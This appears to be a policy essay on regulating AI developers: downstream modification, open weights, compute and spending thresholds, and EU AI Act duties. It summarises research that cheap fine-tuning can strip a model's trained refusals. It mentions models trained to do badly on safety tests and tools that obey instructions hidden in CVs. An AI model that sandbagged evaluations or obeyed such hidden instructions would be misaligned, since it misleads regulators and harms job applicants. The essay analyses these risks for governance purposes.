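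The result is therefore a warning about low standards for downstream firms in markets where developers already invest in safety. The recruitment tool could come close to this situation under the AI Act. If it runs on a model below the systemic-risk tier, the software firm has the demanding duties and the developer mainly has to provide documentation.

### How long safeguards last

In the game, the specialist can only make a model safer or leave it alone, but real downstream developers can also make it more dangerous. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a downstream developer can do this by weakening the safeguards that came with the model or by improving the model's abilities, including some that help people do harm.

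Studies from 2023 and 2024, which Williams and colleagues review, found that further training could undo a model's trained refusals at fairly low cost while leaving most of its abilities intact. This could happen by accident, even when a business trained the model on harmless data. Some customers could also do it deliberately on a hosted model without the developer noticing. Developers have been working on sturdier safeguards, so these results may not hold for every current model, but the results are a good reason not to assume a safeguard will survive modification.

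The accidental cases matter most for ordinary businesses. Suppose the software firm trains a hosted model on thousands of old CVs. The training makes the model better at ranking applicants, but also more willing to help with requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The firm tests the ranking and sees an improvement. It has no obvious reason to test whether the model will now help someone attack a hospital, and it may know too little about the original training to realise that it should.

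Improving a model's abilities can also be cheap. Davidson and colleagues, whose work Williams and colleagues cite, studied techniques that developers apply after the main training. Most of these techniques improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer's tests before release can therefore underestimate what its model will be able to do a year later.

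How much a developer can do about any of this depends mainly on where the model runs.

| Safeguard | Hosted model, used as supplied | Hosted model, retrained by a customer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work for most requests | May weaken, sometimes by accident | Anyone with a copy can weaken them |
| Filters the developer runs outside the model | Work if well designed | Can stay in place | Absent unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
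| Account checks and monitoring | Available | Available, and can cover the retraining too | Unavailable on other people's machines |
| Repairs after release | Reach everyone | Reach everyone if the developer also updates retrained versions | Reach only those who install them |

The safest arrangement for a hosted model combines trained refusals with safeguards that customers can't alter. Williams and colleagues report that many developers say they monitor for breaches of their terms, and that some limit how customers can retrain their models. But monitoring can mean storing private conversations for a long time, and a developer worried about its duties might ban useful and safe modifications.

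Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of harm from modified models, partly because it is hard to trace harm to a particular modification. In their clearest example, modified image models have helped people make more realistic deepfakes.

### After the weights are published

Two events in the summer of 2026, described in Laufer's article, show how much control depends on who holds the weights. In June, the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. Moonshot could not have withdrawn the model in the same way, because other people now had copies.

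If the developer can prevent a harm at lower cost than anyone else, it has to act before it publishes the weights. Because others can modify the published model, the developer should also test what the model can do after such changes.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, makes one of the best cases for open weights in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He accepts that a release is effectively irreversible, but objects to treating it as the only decision that matters. A model developer controls training, testing and release. A site that distributes models controls its security checks and what it tells users about a model's origin. The firm that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model. Buytaert would give each of them duties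 that match their control.

Drupal already works roughly like this. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the site's owner is responsible. But when a researcher privately reports a security flaw in Drupal, the project's security team prepares a fix and tells site owners to install it. Buytaert also points to bars, which in many US states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

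Open weights have considerable benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own computers, so its patients' letters never leave the building. It can keep using a version it has tested, without worrying that the supplier will change it. It also depends less on a handful of large companies. Buytaert fears that rules only those companies could satisfy would protect them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer.

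Open weights can also change who the cheapest avoider is. In the example with 500 businesses, suppose the developer refuses to repair its model. If the weights are public, a security firm or a group of volunteers may be able to repair it and share the result, so that the 500 businesses don't each have to pay for a separate fix. With a hosted model, they would have to wait for the developer. A shared repair helps when the people running the model want it to be safe, but it doesn't stop the stranger, who can keep using the old version.

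Buytaert would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country or website. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something comparable. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this point, but he expected that one eventually would.

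This test is sensible in one respect, because blocking a model does little if another with the same abilities is already public. But the demand for clear evidence is harder to justify when the decision is irreversible. A government that delays a harmless model by three months loses three months of its benefits, but it can't undo a release that turns out to be seriously dangerous. That difference supports requiring less evidence for a short delay than for a permanent ban, at least for models more capable than anything already public. It also supports mandatory testing, because otherwise nobody may have the evidence in time.

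The two sides of the debate over open-weight models disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Buytaert reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights after US officials considered measures that could restrict the use of Chinese models. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Buytaert would also give developers duties on testing and release decisions. The two sides still disagree mostly about how dangerous a model has to be before a government may stop its publication, and who has to prove it.

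### Rules for businesses that modify models

If downstream developers can undo a safeguard, the law could regulate them too, but there are a great many of them, ranging from individuals and university researchers to multinational companies. Williams and colleagues cite a count of over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They also report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023.

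Williams and colleagues consider three options. The first is to put duties on downstream developers, such as testing modified models and reporting incidents. A regulator could then act against a firm that had made a model dangerous, without waiting for the original developer to intervene. But the regulator would have far more companies to supervise, and compliance costs would fall hardest on small ones. Some firms also have too little access to the model to find or fix the problem.

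Under the second option, the original developer would have to guard against risky modifications. It could check who its customers are, say which modifications are unsafe, monitor retraining and leave a margin for later improvements when it assesses a model's abilities. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but no developer can foresee every modification, and many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models. If the rule applied only to the original developer, a company forbidden to train on certain data could also get around this by setting up a subsidiary to do it.

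The third option is to pass no new rules on modification and rely on voluntary guidance or clearer liability law. This would put little burden on small firms, and liability can cover dangers that legislators didn't foresee. But busy firms may ignore guidance, and victims may struggle to prove which company's mistake caused the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend combining these options over time. They say governments should first issue guidance, and any law on developers of foundation models should require them to account for later modifications. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models before deciding whether to regulate downstream firms. If governments do regulate these firms, Williams and colleagues suggest covering only those that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way or have other reasons to believe the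 modification could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a substantial amount of computing power. The European Commission's guidelines already treat a firm as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

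Firms covered by the proposal would have to register with a regulator. They would also have to show either that their changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or that they had dealt with that risk, for example by confining the model to a restricted environment.

The proposal would suit a large security company that trains a model to attack networks so that it can test its clients' defences. It would spare the software firm whose work on CVs accidentally weakened a model's refusals, unless the firm had some warning. The original developer would be better placed to detect that problem. The proposal would do little about a criminal who downloads a model and removes its safeguards, because he won't register. The law has to rely on the developer's decision whether to publish, the hospital's defences and the police to deal with him.

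## Choosing who is covered: computing power, tested ability or company

A law that puts duties on the developers of the most capable models needs a way to identify those developers. Lawmakers can look at how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do in tests, or the company itself, for example how much it spends on research. The AI Act relies mainly on computing power, and California uses both computing power and revenue.

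### From 10²⁵ operations to a Commission decision

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this figure. The European Commission must change it when better algorithms or more efficient hardware mean that it no longer reflects the state of the art.

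The European Commission describes the rest of the process in its guidance:

1. A developer that passes the threshold, or learns that it is going to, must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most.
2. In the notification, the developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason.
3. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the developer hears the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold.
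4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

A developer that ignores the duties while it waits for an answer takes a risk, because if it loses the argument, the duties will have applied all along.

The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The criteria also include reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. If 12,000 recruitment firms and other businesses paid for a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the Commission could designate it, provided its impact were equivalent to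 that of the most advanced models. This partly answers critics who want reach to count, although the Commission would have to designate each model separately.

Under Article 52, the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

### Estimating training compute

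A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

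6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens is below it:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those in use. The table adds an invented model of this kind, along with a very large conventional one.

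| Parameters in use | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion (of 1 trillion) | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes, just |

The Commission also uses a much lower figure, 10²³, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. By the same formula, training a model with 1 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would reach that figure.

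The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer rewards good results. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite estimates that training after pretraining took 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow. If it reached half, the total for the 70-billion-parameter model would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU threshold.

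Both laws count this extra training. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes whatever a developer does before release to improve the model's abilities, such as generating artificial training data. The definition on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An outsider who knows only a model's size and the amount of text used to train it could therefore misjudge whether it meets either threshold.

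Neither threshold includes the computing power a model uses when it runs. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering instead of 1,000, it uses a hundred times as much computing power and will often give a better answer, but its training compute is the same. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this method widely known. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. That model would almost certainly have been below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, the California bill vetoed that same month.

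### One-third of the original

The Commission also uses computing power to decide when a business that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. Under its non-binding guidelines, that happens when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens. If the software firm behind the recruitment tool retrained this model on 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it would use 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, 100,000 times less than the threshold. Even a firm that passed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the new training data, not the whole model.

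The rule protects small firms very well, but it is a poor guide to danger. Williams and colleagues report that changes that take little computing power can remove a model's refusals or improve its abilities. A criminal group could make a model much more useful for attacking hospitals with far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A firm that did use a third would have come close to building a new model, so it is reasonable to call it a provider at that point.

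### Whether computing power still indicates ability

Among models of the same age, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations to train would take less than the EU threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months.

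How regulators should adjust the computing power threshold depends on its purpose. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, they should divide the threshold by six every year, and it would soon apply to a very large number of developers. If they want to cover only the few leading models, they should base the threshold on the computing power those models use, which may mean raising it. The AI Act's instruction that the threshold reflect the state of the art suggests that it is meant to cover the leading models, which fits the Act's disputed "most advanced" wording.

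Figures from Anthropic show that computing power can be a poor measure of a model's ability. On 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

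This is awkward for California's SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Anthropic probably remains covered. A company becomes a "frontier developer" in California by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that at least one Claude model was above it. The heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, a figure Anthropic easily exceeds. However, duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover the Claude models below the threshold. A competitor with equally capable models could avoid the law altogether if it never trained one above the threshold.

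The obvious remedy is a lower threshold, and a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would set it at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and thinks the bill's costs would favour the best-funded laboratories over smaller developers.

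Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken Sacks's comparison. Most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, so 10²⁵ is much closer to the frontier than he assumes. But he has a good point about what happens "eventually". If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. As chips get cheaper, more companies will pass the threshold, whether or not their models are dangerous.

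### Testing models instead

A regulator could judge models directly by their ability. Article 51 already lets a model qualify on the basis of "indicators and benchmarks" as well as computing power. In the AI Security Institute's tests on its Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. A regulator could not have predicted this difference from the two models' training compute alone.

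Ball and Ramakrishnan see several problems with using a model's abilities to decide whether the law applies. Researchers disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them. Some dangers may first appear during training, when a model is hardest to assess, so a developer could not know in advance whether the law would apply. One of the main reasons to regulate is to find out what models can do, which is difficult if the law applies only once those abilities are known.

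They also worry that developers will have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law. A company that spends months testing whether its model can help with biological weapons could end up with more duties than a careless competitor whose model is just as dangerous. Legislators could reduce this problem by having a public body run the tests, or by requiring tests from every developer above a threshold that does not depend on the results.

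A simpler measurement is pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Companies often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each laboratory not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He wanted to pace development, but a legislator could also use loss to decide which models to cover.

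Loss has one clear advantage over computing power. It does not change when a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with fewer operations. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what they know about coding and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network.

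### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would base coverage on the company. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration, and they would also consider counting only spending on computing power. In 2025 they counted five to ten American firms at the frontier. After writing the paper, Ball worked at the White House science office, and Ziosi and colleagues list him as now working at OpenAI.

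One argument for covering companies rather than models is that some dangers do not come from any particular model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to catch such problems. A law based on the properties of models would do little to prevent any of this.

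Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that removes knowledge of how to create biological threats from a very capable agent, but also has a weaker model that retains it. Each might pass its own tests, but the agent could get the missing information from the weaker model. Similarly, hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, even if each is far below the threshold.

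They add that rules on models depend on definitions that would be very hard to write. If a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does that use count as training? If a covered model produces a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold, should the law cover the new model too? States could answer differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer whatever answer kept them just below the threshold.

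A company-based law would avoid most of these questions. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in anything it was training, storing or using, and report big decisions in between. Because reports would not be tied to each "new model", it would not matter legally whether an upgrade was a new model or a new version of an old one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development is more like banking than drug manufacturing, because models change quickly and a developer has to keep monitoring them after release. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. With banks, they supervise the whole institution, since a bank's products can become dangerous overnight when something fails elsewhere in the bank.

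The incidents of 2026 support the argument for covering companies rather than individual models. Much of the legal dispute over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face concerns whether the AI Act covers a research model that the company never released. That question would hardly matter if the law covered OpenAI as a company, including its internal testing. Kaplan says that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though individual Claude models used less of it than outsiders thought. A company's total spending on computing power may therefore indicate its position better than the size of any single training run.

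### Spin-offs, cheap models and harmless giants

A company could try to get around a spending threshold by dividing itself up, for example by moving $1.5 billion of yearly research spending into three subsidiaries that each spend $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Banking law has tests for common control, and labour law can treat several companies as one integrated business. With so few firms at the frontier, evasion would also be easy to notice. California already adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

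A real spin-off is harder to deal with. If ten researchers leave a leading company, start an independent firm and train a very capable model for $50 million, the new firm would fall below a $1 billion threshold without having evaded anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that cheap but dangerous models would be a serious problem for their approach, and that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate them. If algorithms became six times as efficient every year and chip prices stayed the same, the computing power to train a $1 billion model would cost about $28 million two years later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already linked the rise in AI-assisted attacks partly to cheap, capable open models. If only a few firms trailing the frontier built models with a particular danger, a separate company-based law could cover them. Otherwise, governments might have to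 restrict who may possess such models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They have more confidence in strengthening critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models. They still want special rules for the leading companies, whose models would carry dangers of their own.

They understate this concession. A company threshold can identify who is likely to build the next dangerous ability, but it does little about the many developers who will have the same ability a year or two later. A cheap model from a small developer may be good enough for someone trying to break into a hospital's computer systems.

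The opposite mistake is to cover a large company whose models are harmless. The sample wording leaves out firms that build only narrow tools, such as software for processing insurance claims. But it would cover a retailer that spent $2 billion on a general-purpose assistant, even if the assistant turned out to be worse than models anyone can download and so added almost nothing to what criminals can already do. This would matter little if the company only had to file a short report twice a year, but continuous inspection of the kind nuclear plants face would waste everyone's time. Legislators could also let the company argue for an exemption, as the AI Act does for models.

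Thresholds in dollars also go out of date. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At the 2026 rate, it spends $1 billion in less than ten days, although some of that pays for serving customers and would not count as research. A $1 billion threshold might have missed Anthropic in 2023, and if spending keeps growing, the same threshold will cover many companies well behind the frontier. Still, legislators can follow company spending more easily than the details of reinforcement learning.

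### Combining the triggers

| | Training compute | Tested ability | Company spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of applying it | Low, once the law settles what counts | High, because experts must test each model and repeat the tests after upgrades | Low, because companies already keep accounts |
| Accuracy | Declining as algorithms improve | Best for known dangers, poor for those nobody tests for | Good at finding the leading developers, poor at finding cheap dangerous models |
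| Likely evasion | Staying just below the threshold, or relying on longer reasoning when the model runs | Weak testing, or training a model to do badly on the tests | Splitting the company, or labelling research as something else |
| Likely false alarm | A large but outdated model | A model that does well in tests but lacks the skills real attacks need | A big spender with weak models |

California will soon have to weigh these strengths and weaknesses, because its Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

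Tested ability does badly on the first two criteria. Training compute does well on both but badly on the third, verification, since outsiders' estimates for Claude models were typically too high until Anthropic corrected them. Spending does fairly well on all three, at least where a company publishes audited accounts that separate research from the cost of serving customers.

Several proposals already mix the triggers. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and applies to organisations that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and put at least $5 million into one model. Reason, a libertarian think tank, worries that developers will face a different definition in every state and would prefer common national and international standards. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection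 Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists company valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, staff numbers and a compute threshold of 10²⁶. It has a separate requirement about what the company's AI systems can do.

How a law combines its thresholds matters as much as where it sets them. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that have both a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in revenue. This spares small companies those duties, but a rich developer can also avoid them by staying below the compute threshold. If either condition were enough, a developer would have to stay below both thresholds to avoid the duties, but the law would also cover rich companies with no frontier model and small companies with one large training run.

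A better combination would use spending on general-purpose AI research to decide which companies have continuing duties, such as securing their tests and reporting incidents. Other developers whose models exceeded a compute threshold near the EU's 10²⁵ operations would only have to notify the regulator and run some basic tests. The regulator could then designate a small developer whose model did alarmingly well in tests, much as the Commission can under Article 51. Models below the compute threshold could still escape notice until someone outside the company tested them. A public testing body could test models with published weights, at least, without the developer's permission.

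California may also decide to apply some duties regardless of any threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that include state-set baseline standards for all AI companies. A small developer just below a threshold would then have duties too, but the standards it had to meet might have been written for much larger companies.

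## What statutes now require of developers and deployers

If the recruitment tool is built on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer, the software firm and the supermarket all have duties under the AI Act.

### One model and one hiring tool

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act gives the developer four main duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
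- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and intrusion.

These duties would be the same if nobody had ever used the model for hiring.

The software firm's duties depend entirely on its system's use in hiring. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 16, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to make sure that the system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

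| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Look for ways in which the tool could reject people unfairly |
| 10 | Use suitable data | Check that the CVs used for training and testing represent the people who will apply |
| 11 and 12 | Keep technical documents and automatic logs | Record how the tool works and what it did |
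| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | Tell the supermarket how accurate the tool is and where it does badly |
| 14 | Design for human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, overrule or stop the ranking |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and security | Test whether instructions hidden in a CV can change its rank |

Foreseeable misuse doesn't make a system high-risk, but once a system has that status, Article 9 requires its provider to consider such misuse too.

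The supermarket's duties are lighter. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires it to follow the software firm's instructions, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and make sure any data it feeds into the tool is relevant and representative. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a store manager who approves the top ten names every Friday but cannot change them would not be enough.

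The supermarket must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it uses such a system on staff, for example when they apply for promotion, it must tell them and their representatives beforehand. If it has reason to think that the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and alert the software firm and the regulator.

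### What has to pass down the chain

The software firm needs information about the model to meet these requirements. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires every developer of a general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk, to give firms that plan to build on it enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations" and to comply with the Act themselves. The minimum information, set out in Annex XII, includes the model's intended tasks, the developer's rules on acceptable use, the technical means of connecting the model to a product, and the type and origin of the training data.

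The AI Office can ask for more, including the developer's test results, but the software firm has no clear right to those results. If a developer's tests show that its model tends to obey instructions hidden in documents, the firm's right to be told depends on whether this tendency counts as a limitation the firm needs to understand. It probably does, but Annex XII does not list it.

Article 25 fills part of the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. A small software firm will still have trouble negotiating with a much larger developer.

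Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier from supplying the documentation, on the assumption that anyone can inspect a published model. But a firm that uses the model may not have the expertise to inspect it.

Information about faults moves up the chain less reliably. If the supermarket finds a serious incident, it must tell the software firm, any importer or distributor, and the regulator, but Article 26 doesn't require it to tell the model's developer. Three firms could each discover that their tools obey hidden instructions, and the developer, the only company able to repair the model, might not hear from any of them. The Code of Practice asks developers to tell downstream firms and users how to report incidents directly to them, but this helps only if those firms and users realise that the fault lies in the model.

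### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 says little about how a developer should assess systemic risk. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies the detail. A company that signs it first writes a framework describing how it will manage these risks. It then takes each model through the following process, at the latest before release:

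1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and keeps those that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. It must also include four specified risks.
2. **Build scenarios.** For each risk, it works out how the harm might happen. In one scenario, an amateur might use the model to break into a hospital through its remote login.
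3. **Evaluate.** It tests the model and gathers other evidence, such as records of past incidents and the abilities of rival models. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** It compares the model with measurable tiers of capability that it has defined in advance, and adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something.
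5. **Mitigate or stop.** If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed. It can add filters, limit access to customers it has checked, or withhold the model, and must then go through the assessment again.
6. **Report.** By the time of release, it gives the AI Office a report justifying its decision, with the test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 working days later.
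7. **Monitor.** After release, it watches how the model behaves and gives independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally updates the report on its most capable models every six months.

The four specified risks are:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, which includes making such weapons much easier to get;
- **loss of control**, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
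- **cyber offence**, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- **harmful manipulation**, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The Code's list includes cyber offence, which covers the stranger's attack on the hospital, but not unfair ranking of job applicants. Discrimination is among the examples that a developer must draw on in the first step, but the developer can drop it after concluding that it isn't specific to the most advanced models. Under the Code, a model's reach can contribute to a systemic risk but isn't enough to create one, so Hacker and colleagues' main complaint about the Act also applies to the Code.

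The Code does, however, require a developer to consider much of the model's setting in making this judgement. As far as it can reasonably foresee, the developer has to account for the software others will build the model into and the computing power they will have when they run it. The possible sources of risk include the number of users, the number and motivation of people likely to misuse the model, and the balance between attack and defence. In its report, the developer must describe how it expects people to use the model, explain its assumptions about the products they will build, and name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail.

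In the hospital example, a developer might argue that its model's hacking skills pose an acceptable risk because it offers the model only through its own servers, where it can close accounts. If the developer later decided to publish the weights, that argument would no longer hold and it would need a new assessment. The Code therefore accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor said about context, but makes the developer responsible for considering it.

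The Code also takes marginal risk into account in its security requirements. A developer doesn't have to meet them for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The fourth step is the weak point because each company writes its own definition of acceptable risk. Two developers could look at the same test results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the Code. But they must justify their criteria to the AI Office, which is better than simply announcing them.

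The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives a developer five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, two days if there is serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and ten days if someone dies. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that doesn't check whether its model was involved may never have to report.

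### The companies that signed

The Commission's first list of signatories of the Code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. The large Chinese developers were not on the list.

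A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same duties. If it follows neither the Code nor a European standard, once there is one, it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55. Meta could design its own process, but it would have to defend it without a text the Commission had already assessed as adequate.

Signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance. The Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Digital Omnibus notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company has complied, whereas a European standard would. The main advantage of signing is that the company and the AI Office can refer to the same document when they discuss compliance.

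### Dates, powers and fines

The AI Office has been able to enforce model developers' duties since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The AI Office can now fine the model's developer over systemic risk, but the software firm and the supermarket don't yet have any high-risk duties. Ordinary discrimination and data protection laws still apply to them.

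This is nearly the reverse of what Italy, France and Germany wanted in 2023, which was binding rules for applications and self-regulation for models.

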